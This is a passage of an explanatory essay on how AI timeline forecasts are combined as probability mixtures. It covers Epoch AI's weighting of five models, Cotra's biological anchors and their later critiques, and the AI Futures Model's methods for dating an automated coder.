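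Seismologists also disagree about whether the weighted average means anything on its own. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, explain the problem with two boys who own biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random, and then one of his coins, the probability of heads is

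$$\tfrac14(0.4+0.3)+\tfrac16(0.7+0.7+0.8)\approx 0.54.$$

If someone picks one of the coins at random before every toss, 54% of a long series of tosses will be heads. But an earthquake site is like a single unknown coin tossed repeatedly, so the long-run frequency is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard and that engineers should also report the spread of the branches. Their opponents hold that the mean is the hazard and that percentiles across the branches have no probabilistic meaning.

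This matters less for AI timelines, because a milestone arrives only once. The probability that the next toss comes up heads is 54% whether or not someone changes the coin afterwards. A planner can therefore use the mixture's single probability, as long as the weights are probabilities that the assumptions hold. The spread is still worth reporting because it indicates how far that probability could move if the planner learned which model to believe.

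Marzocchi and colleagues go further and treat the models' outputs as a sample from a wider distribution of expert opinion, which they then estimate. This requires the models to be an unbiased sample, with weights that account for strong correlations between them. Grandori and others argued in 1998 that the outputs of several models are not a sample of a random variable, because their average and spread depend on which models the analyst chose to include. This objection applies to Marzocchi and colleagues' approach, and especially to its use with AI timeline models, because modellers often borrow from one another, as Kwa did.

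### Epoch AI's combination of five models

In early 2023 Epoch AI used staff judgment to combine five models of when transformative AI would arrive. One was biological anchors, itself a mixture whose weights Cotra had set by judgment. Another was Davidson's semi-informative priors. The "phase transitions" model used past shifts to faster modes of economic growth to estimate when the next shift would come. The "insights-based" model estimated what share of the necessary discoveries researchers had already made and assumed that the rest would arrive at a steady rate. The fifth model forecast when engineers would achieve whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating all of it on a computer.

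Eight staff members estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and methods were "essentially accurate". Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to sum to one and averaged them across the team. People disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Individual weights on biological anchors, for example, ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.

| Model | Average weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
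|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Epoch AI's combined result | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

Most of the models came with probabilities for only a few dates, so Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, which is often used for waiting times, to each model's known points. It then took the weighted average of the five cumulative curves. The combined median was 2089, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2032 and a 90% chance by 3022.

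The fitted curves changed the answer noticeably. The table's highest figure for 2030 is 8%, from biological anchors, so a weighted average could reach 8% only with all the weight on that model. Averaging the table's figures directly gives 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, which would put the median a few years before 2100. The fitted curves presumably missed some of the points they were meant to pass through. A gamma distribution also reaches 100% eventually, so the method assumed under every model that transformative AI is certain to arrive.

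Epoch AI justified the weighted average with the law of total probability, using each weight as a proxy for the probability that a model's assumptions hold. It handled five judgment-based forecasts differently. These were a survey of AI researchers, the Metaculus forecast, a forecast by a team called Samotsvety, and the personal views of Cotra and of Holden Karnofsky. For these, staff estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated, and Epoch AI combined the forecasts by a weighted geometric mean of their odds:

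$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_k\left(\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\right)^{w_k}.$$

Its reason was that such forecasts already take everything into account. Metaculus forecasters and Karnofsky weigh overlapping evidence, and several of them can be well calibrated at once. They don't represent rival assumptions of which only one is right, so the law of total probability doesn't apply. Epoch AI chose the geometric mean of odds as good practice for combining what forecasters know.

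The odds rule would be a bad choice for rival models, because a single zero makes the result zero. Models A and B, the invented examples from the first section, gave 30% and 0% for arrival by the start of 2030. Their equal mixture gives 15%, which is reasonable for someone who can't tell which model is right, but the odds rule gives 0%. The choice makes less difference in Epoch AI's data. The five judgment-based forecasts for 2050 are so close that both rules give 57%. For the five models, the odds rule would lower the probability of arrival by 2050 from 29% to 24%.

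The judgment-based forecasts had a combined median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. A reader of the version Epoch posted on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the two medians average to 2067 and asked how much weight each group should get. Apart from the problem with averaging medians, merging the groups would count some evidence twice, because Cotra derived her personal forecast from an updated version of her own model and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table.

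### Objections to the 2089 median

Epoch AI warned that the models did not all define the milestone in the same way. In the law of total probability, E has to be the same event in every term. The emulation model forecasts when brain emulation becomes possible, and transformative AI could arrive long before that by another route. Another forum reader objected that emulation is a separate path, for which a weighted average is the wrong operation. If two paths are independent and either is enough, the probability that at least one succeeds by time t is

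$$1-(1-F_1(t))(1-F_2(t)).$$

With 47% for biological anchors and 25% for emulation by 2050, treating the two paths as independent gives a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, while any mixture of the two gives between 25% and 47%. The paths are unlikely to be independent, and a reply in the same discussion pointed out that many of the other models implicitly include emulation. The emulation model also had a weight of only 0.03, so it could not distort the total much. But the objection is right in principle, and it would matter a lot for a mixture that gave large weights to separate paths.

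A more serious problem is that the weights were not clearly the kind of probabilities a mixture needs. Staff were asked for probabilities, but Epoch AI described their answers as a rough measure of relative trustworthiness and asked readers not to take them too literally. More importantly, the models are not mutually exclusive. Semi-informative priors gives the probability that someone should hold if they know little more than how much research has gone into AI and that it hasn't yet succeeded. Its answer can be sound for that person, while the answer from biological anchors is sound for someone who knows more. If both models can be right, their weights can't be shares of a single 100%. The 2089 median is therefore best read as a compromise between ways of reasoning rather than as what the eight staff members believed. Epoch AI said that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's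 overall views.

Rescaling also removed any probability that all five models were wrong. Someone who thought each model had a 10% chance of being essentially accurate would have ended up with weights of 0.2, the same as someone who gave each 20%. No choice of weights could have produced a high probability of early arrival, because the five models' highest figure for 2030 was 8%. The judgment-based forecasts for that year ranged from 12% to 29%. Epoch AI took this gap as a sign that people were using information or reasoning that none of the models contained. The gap is good evidence that the five models did not cover every case. Updated compute-based models have since moved to a central date of about 2030, which was very early in the 2023 mixture's distribution.

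### Keeping a share for "none of these"

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have a name for what a set of models leaves out. Separate NRC guidance on risk analysis lists *completeness uncertainty* alongside uncertainty about parameters and about models. A mixture can include it as a *residual hypothesis*, a share r of the probability for the case in which none of the component models is right:

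$$F(t)=(1-r)\sum_{k} w_k F_k(t)+r\,F_0(t).$$

Here $F_0(t)$ is the probability of arrival by time t if all the models are wrong. The other weights shrink in proportion, so a residual weight of 20% would cut the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.40 and on semi-informative priors from 0.28 to about 0.22.

The size of the residual r depends on what it means for a model to be "right". No AI timeline model is exactly true (the M-open case), so requiring exact truth would make r 100%. A more useful definition counts a model as right if the forecaster would adopt its probabilities on learning that its main assumptions were roughly true and its rivals' were not. This definition also fixes the weighted sum, because each model's output then equals the forecaster's probability given that the model is right.

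The forecaster can then estimate r directly, before weighting the models, or weight each model without rescaling and see how far the total falls short of one. If the total exceeds one, the hypotheses overlap and need redefining. The forecaster can also list the assumptions that all the models share, such as the absence of a government-imposed slowdown, and estimate the chance that at least one fails. Past forecasts provide another check. If outcomes fell well outside the range of all the models in 3 out of 20 comparable cases, 15% would be a natural starting point for r. Comparable cases are hard to find for AI, so r will remain a judgment, but that is no reason to set it to zero.

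Choosing $F_0$ is harder, because it describes a world in which the available models don't work. Leaving out the residual doesn't avoid the choice. If the mixture without a residual gives p for some date and $F_0$ gives q, the new probability is (1 − r)p + rq, which equals p only if q equals p. Dropping the residual therefore amounts to assuming that, if every model is wrong, their average is still right. These are the results of adding a 20% residual to the direct weighted average of Epoch AI's five models:

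| If all the models are wrong | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their average is still right | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| The combined judgment-based forecast is right | 10% | 34% | 58% |
| AI arrives after 2100 or never | 5% | 23% | 41% |

The residual moves the median to around 2080 in the second row and beyond 2100 in the third. Even if the forecaster has no idea what to use for $F_0$, the probability of arrival by 2050 must lie between 23%, if the residual contributes nothing, and 43%, if it contributes the full 20 points.

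A residual with a wide distribution also protects against outcomes that every model rules out. If the event comes in 2095, models A and B both give it a density of zero, so any mixture of them has a log score of minus infinity. Adding a 10% residual spread evenly over the two centuries from 2027 raises the score to −7.6. A modest residual lowers the score only slightly when the models turn out to be good. If the event comes in 2034, for example, adding the residual lowers the equal mixture's score from −2.84 to −2.94.

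## How the biological anchors were merged into one distribution

The biological anchors model, which had half the weight in Epoch AI's combination, has six components and a residual. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She split the question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when that much computation would become affordable. The six anchors are alternative estimates of the computation required.

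### Six estimates of the computation required

Cotra counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ per second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. The *Lifetime* anchor starts from this figure. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because existing AI systems needed much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and partly because artificial objects tend to cost far more to make than their natural counterparts. She called the choice of factor somewhat arbitrary.

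The *Evolution* anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three *neural network* anchors use the brain's speed instead of a historical total. Cotra assumed that the AI would run on about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. It would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in line with the proportions of existing networks. The cost of training is then

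$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

F is the computation the AI uses per *subjective second*, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of pieces of training experience needed, with α around 0.8. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the AI has improved it. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but an AI that must learn to master new skills might need months or years of experience for each piece of feedback. The three neural network anchors differ only in H, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty.

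The *Genome* anchor combines a long horizon with a very small number of parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ |
| Short Horizon | Brain-like network, typical horizon of 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, typical horizon of 5 years | 3 × 10³³ |
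| Medium Horizon | Brain-like network, typical horizon of 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long Horizon | Brain-like network, typical horizon of 1 year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The medians span 13 factors of ten. Each anchor is also a wide distribution, so neighbouring anchors overlap.

### Removing requirements that companies could already meet

The Lifetime and Short Horizon distributions originally gave some probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra reasoned that if this much computation, or even a few hundred times more, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She removed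 all the probability below 10²³ FLOP, none above 10²⁷, and a gradually decreasing share in between, with half removed at 10²⁵. This removed about 30% of the Lifetime distribution, 10% of the Short Horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. She then rescaled each distribution to total 100%.

The Lifetime anchor had given substantial probability to amounts that turned out not to be enough, so Bayes' rule requires lowering its weight as well as rescaling its distribution. Suppose two anchors each start with a weight of 50%, and the evidence rules out 30% of the first distribution and none of the second. The surviving shares are 35% and 50%, which rescale to weights of 41% and 59%.

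Cotra made the reduction by judgment, and described the evidence as counting against the Lifetime anchor by almost a factor of two. A loss of 30% justifies a factor of only 1.4. Her final weights imply that, without the cut, the Lifetime anchor would have had about 7% rather than 5%, and the Short Horizon anchor 21% rather than 20%. The cut changed the weights very little, but it raised the median of the Lifetime distribution from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

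### From cumulative judgments to weights

Cotra started with Evolution, the anchor that required the most computation, and gave a 90% probability that this amount or less would be enough. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Human designers could also use smaller populations than nature did, and clearer tests of ability. She thought a critic could defend 75%, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

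Next she put an 80% probability on the Long Horizon amount or less being enough. She regarded this anchor as a "naive default", because it extends existing methods to a brain-sized network without assuming any shortcut for learning long tasks. She could see how someone might put this probability as low as one-third.

She then weighted the four cheapest anchors individually and found the remaining weights by subtraction:

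| Anchor | Weight | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short Horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium Horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long Horizon | 80% − 65% = 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 90% − 80% = 10% | 90% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% |

The Lifetime anchor got only 5% because AI systems consistently needed many more examples than a person to learn a comparable task. The Short Horizon anchor got 20% because several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation. She gave the Genome anchor 10%. She doubted that anyone would soon design a network as compact as a genome, because if that were possible, an AI that could quickly learn new video games should have cost only a few million dollars to train, and nobody had one. But she thought the genome might indicate how much long-horizon experience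 an ordinary network needs. Medium Horizon seemed the most likely to her because feedback over hours or days should allow much more valuable work than feedback over seconds, and various shortcuts could plausibly bring a horizon of many months down to that range.

Cumulative judgments suit this problem because the events are nested. If 10³¹ FLOP is enough, so is 10⁴¹. Cotra defined each weight as the probability that the *minimum* requirement follows that anchor's distribution. There is only one minimum, so the weights are close to probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses, which the law of total probability requires. The hypotheses still overlap, because a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP would fit both the Genome and the Medium Horizon anchors.

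The drawback of subtraction is that Cotra never assessed the Long Horizon and Evolution weights directly, so they depend on all the other judgments. Someone who wanted one-third instead of 80% couldn't just lower the Long Horizon weight, because the four anchors that require less compute already add up to 65%. They would have to reduce those weights too.

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that even the Evolution anchor's compute estimate is too low. Cotra had no way to estimate the requirement in that case, so she assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century. This limits the combined probability of transformative AI by 2100 to 90%. She set aside no weight for the opposite case, a route that needs less compute and that none of the anchors describes.

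### Converting requirements into dates

A requirement becomes affordable when a developer's budget can buy that much computation. In Epoch AI's summary of the report, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of one million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation required.

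Let B(t) be the computation a developer can afford in year t, and let $A_k(t)$ be the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020 under anchor k. If $G_k(x)$ is the anchor's probability that the 2020 requirement is at most x, its probability of affordable training by year t is

$$F_k(t)=G_k\big(A_k(t)\,B(t)\big).$$

If algorithms improve equally under every anchor, then $A_k(t)$ is the same A(t) throughout, and the mixture of dates is

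$$\sum_k w_k F_k(t)=\sum_k w_k\,G_k\big(A(t)B(t)\big)=G\big(A(t)B(t)\big),$$

where $G=\sum_k w_k G_k$ is the mixture of requirements. It then makes no difference whether the analyst mixes the requirements first and converts the result, or converts each anchor first and mixes the dates. If $A_k(t)$ differs between anchors, there is no single number to put into G, and the analyst has to convert each anchor separately.

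In Part 4 of her report, Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 3.5 years under the Lifetime anchor, every three years under Short Horizon and Genome, and every two years under Medium Horizon, Long Horizon and Evolution. She capped the improvement by 2100 at about 100-fold for Lifetime and Short Horizon, 1,000-fold for Genome and Medium Horizon, 10,000-fold for Long Horizon and 100,000-fold for Evolution. Her spreadsheet has a separate halving time and limit for each anchor.

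The difference can be large. Suppose that late in the century a developer can afford 10³⁴ FLOP and algorithms have reached their limits. Under the Long Horizon anchor, the median requirement has fallen from 10³⁸ to 10³⁴, so the probability that training is affordable is 50%. Mixing the requirements first and then applying a 1,000-fold improvement to the whole distribution would in effect set the Long Horizon median at 10³⁵ and give a lower probability. Cotra's assumptions also bring the anchors closer together. The gap between the Lifetime and Evolution medians shrinks from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to 10 in 2100.

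The trends for hardware prices and spending were the same under every anchor, and each was a single curve rather than a distribution.

### The median and its 2022 revision

The calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. More aggressive settings gave a median of about 2040, and more conservative ones about 2090. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of early arrival because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it probably understated the chance of arrival in later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

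In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives several reasons. She now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, without first automating the rest of science. An AI that does this might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so a short training horizon seemed more plausible. She also added an anchor based on simply scaling up language models to roughly brain size.

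These changes amount to putting more weight on anchors that require less computation. Cotra also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated. At the growth rates she had assumed for the years after 2025, a tenfold correction brings every anchor's date forward by two to three years, regardless of the weights.

### Objections to the anchors as a set

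Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that we can infer little about how much computation a machine needs from the amount used by brains or evolution, because machines would use it very differently. He also expected researchers to discover better methods long before they could afford to run existing ones at the scale Cotra described, which would make her calculation irrelevant. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) paraphrases him as saying that when AGI is only two years away, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts it 30 years away.

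In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are useful for setting bounds on the date. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and granted that the calculation assumes developers will build AI in one particular way. But he argued that if training one enormous network would work, cheaper methods could only make the date earlier.

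This is a reasonable defence of the anchors, but it makes them poorly suited to a mixture, where each component should be a best estimate of the probability of arrival by each date. If the anchors instead give a latest plausible date, averaging them with other models' best estimates will make the combined date too late. The Evolution anchor in particular is closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate, because Cotra left it at the full 10⁴¹ FLOP even though she saw straightforward ways to improve on evolution.

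David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to the averaging. In the passage quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that the anchors all measure the same quantity, so a pure Bayesian would multiply their densities and rescale the result. For example, if two bell-shaped distributions for the exponent of the requirement are centred on 28 and 41, each with a standard deviation of three, their product is a single hump centred on 34.5 with a standard deviation of 2.1, whereas their equal mixture keeps both humps and has relatively little probability near 34.5. Roodman acknowledged that multiplication could put the answer in a "no-man's-land" between the two estimates. He wanted Cotra to look for a single framework that could explain the disagreement, rather than apply the rule mechanically. He proposed one in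 which AI researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution and each training run corresponds to a lifetime.

Forum readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than independent measurements. A short horizon and a long horizon can't both describe the first transformative AI that developers could build, so multiplying their distributions makes no sense. The readers are right, given how Cotra defined her weights. Multiplication would suit two noisy readings of one thermometer, but only one of the anchors can be true, so a mixture is the better way to combine them. Roodman's search for a unified framework is still a good idea and resembles the continuous model expansion that Draper recommended.

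Critics have also disputed individual anchors, sometimes proposing hugely different values. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected objections to the Evolution anchor. Several critics wanted to add the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. One estimate, for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth, was 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy that the Earth receives from the sun to calculate an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, preferred to cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

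The Evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight, so even a requirement of 10⁶⁰ FLOP could lower the combined probability for any date by at most ten percentage points. If the anchor adds almost nothing to the probability of arrival by 2050, cutting its weight to 3% and dividing the other 7 percentage points among the remaining anchors in proportion to their weights raises that probability from 47% to about 51%.

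### The shared error in algorithmic progress

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. Her projections for spending and hardware prices were close, but her projection for algorithms was much too low. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured figure was about 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year.

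Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress towards transformative AI that way. Alexander argues that the AlexNet rate was instead too slow, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements, and progress is faster on hard tasks. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

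Later measurements confirm that her rate was too slow but differ on the true one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 90% interval runs from two to 22 months, so even its slow end is faster than Cotra's quickest assumption, a halving every two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and includes improvements made after the initial stage of training, which Ho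 and colleagues leave out. If that is the better measure, 200% is also too low.

Alexander estimates that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from smaller errors in the same direction, including her decision not to account for training runs getting longer.

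The effect on each anchor is easy to estimate. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Starting from there and ignoring all limits on growth, effective compute reaches the anchors' medians in these years:

| Anchor | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short Horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
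| Medium Horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long Horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster growth nearly halves the wait for every anchor. Weights only change how much each row counts, so they cannot correct an error in the choice of column. A forecaster who used the slower column could still have reached a median of about 2031 by putting roughly half the weight on the Lifetime anchor. But they would have been offsetting an unrelated mistake about algorithms by believing strongly in the anchor that Cotra considered the least likely.

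Averaging seems to have worked better for the disagreement that Cotra did model. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only Medium Horizon would barely change the result. He considers this anchor the most plausible today, partly because METR's measurements show AI agents completing tasks that take people hours. But the length of task an AI can finish isn't the same as the horizon it needed in training, and Cotra herself thought that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. The true requirement remains unknown, so the evidence that the anchors were about right comes mainly from agreement with later forecasts. When Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

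Some critics had noticed the weak input early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that the model restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but added that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether algorithmic efficiency was now doubling every year. Around the same time, Hobbhahn argued that the model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and hardware prices as fixed values rather than distributions.

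Hobbhahn's remedy in effect adds the growth rate as another branching point in the mixture. For simplicity, this example treats each anchor's requirement as equal to its median. With Cotra's weights, the slower column gives a 5% chance that training is affordable by the start of 2033, because only the Lifetime anchor has been reached. The faster column gives 65%. A forecaster in 2020 who had put 10% on the faster growth would have got 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 65%, or 11%, more than double the original 5%. Equal weights on the two growth rates would have given 35%.

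## How the AI Futures Model mixes three ways of forecasting automated coding

Like the biological anchors model, the AI Futures Model turns a compute requirement into a date, but it estimates the requirement from trends in recent AI systems instead of from brains and evolution. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI system that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers if it could not keep both.

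Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project used only one trend to set the requirement, the length of tasks that AI can finish. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April, the project still considered task length the best single piece of evidence on when AI would automate coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added two methods. One uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses company revenue.

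They had two complaints about task length. Nobody knows what length an AC needs, or whether any finite length would be enough, and people disagree about whether the trend is superexponential, a weakness that Kwa had also pointed out in his METR note. The first problem shows up in the April update, where Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years of work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months and exponential growth, that change alone moves the AC's predicted arrival about six months earlier.

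### Three estimates of the compute an AC needs

One part of the AI Futures Model calculates how much coding humans and AI can do together at each level of effective compute. It has three unknowns:

- how much AI speeds up coding today
- how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, which determines whether automation spreads gradually or almost all at once
- the level of effective compute at which AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks, which is the requirement for an AC.

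The forecasters estimate current uplift directly, whichever method they use. In the task-length method, they extend the trend to the task length they think an automated coder needs to reach, then find the effective compute at that point.

The revenue method works similarly. The forecasters measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the model, multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor adds the same number of points each time. The leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year in August. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company to have when it first builds an AC. They expect growth to slow, so they set the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error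 in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

The uplift method calculates the requirement from an estimate of how fast uplift is growing, so nobody has to choose the requirement directly. Rapid growth implies that AI is moving quickly through the range of coding tasks and must be near the end of it.

The model runs each method separately and combines the results in a mixture. Each of the three forecasters chose their own parameter values and weights. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to an automated coder, and because uplift minus one grows closer to exponentially than task length does when effective compute grows exponentially. It keeps task length in the mixture because task length is easier to measure than uplift and more directly related to coding ability than revenue.

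Later evidence supports giving task length less weight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of task length with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the tasks AI completes in real research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the trend itself too steep, whereas a forecaster could allow for a constant gap by requiring a longer task length.

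According to the forecasters, the three methods gave quite similar dates, so no choice of weights could have moved the combined median far. The median of a mixture always lies between the earliest and latest medians of its components, because every component's cumulative probability is below 50% before the earliest median and at least 50% by the latest.

### The uplift calculation

A simpler model with three parameters gives results similar to the full uplift method. Uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the part that grows is uplift minus one. If it grows exponentially, with a doubling time of d, and u is the current uplift and U the uplift at which an AC arrives, the wait is

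$$t=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the AC in May 2028.

His figure for current uplift is a compromise between very different estimates. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An April 2026 survey of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

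The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

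He accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has been growing. He is right if staff exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor in both surveys, because the factor then cancels out. However, the two surveys are not quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median for staff selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

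Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time gives these results:

| Input changed | Wait | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The forecast depends much less on the required uplift than on the current uplift. Most of the uncertainty in the uplift method is in the starting value, whereas the task-length method has a fairly well measured starting value and a vague target. Using uplift is still an improvement, because better surveys and experiments can narrow down its current value now, while nobody can check the task-length target until an AC exists.

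The target of 20 isn't an independent estimate either. The full model gives a median of 32, which the forecasters lowered because the model doesn't account for AI doing some tasks less efficiently than people. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether a speed-up can show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers, since an AI that greatly multiplies human work may produce nothing alone. Suppose AI does 95% of coding tasks instantly and humans do the rest. Uplift is then 20, but without the humans the last 5% never gets done. The full model avoids this problem by defining the AC as the point where AI can do every task, but the simple model assumes that this happens at a certain uplift.

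### Agreement between the methods

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo went further and made his final forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

A mixture can't supply that extra confidence, because when its components have the same mean, its variance is the weighted average of theirs. To justify a narrower distribution, Kokotajlo has to treat the methods as separate measurements of one quantity, as Roodman wanted to do with the biological anchors. That makes more sense here than it did for the anchors, because all three methods could be roughly right about the compute an AC needs. But if they can all be roughly right, they are not mutually exclusive, so their weights are closer to ratings of trust than to the probabilities that the law of total probability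 requires.

But agreement between the methods is evidence that they are reliable only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that the methods are reliable, and that reliable methods would agree this closely 60% of the time, but unreliable ones with unrelated errors only 10% of the time. Their agreement then raises the probability that they are reliable to 86%. If shared inputs would make even unreliable methods agree 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%.

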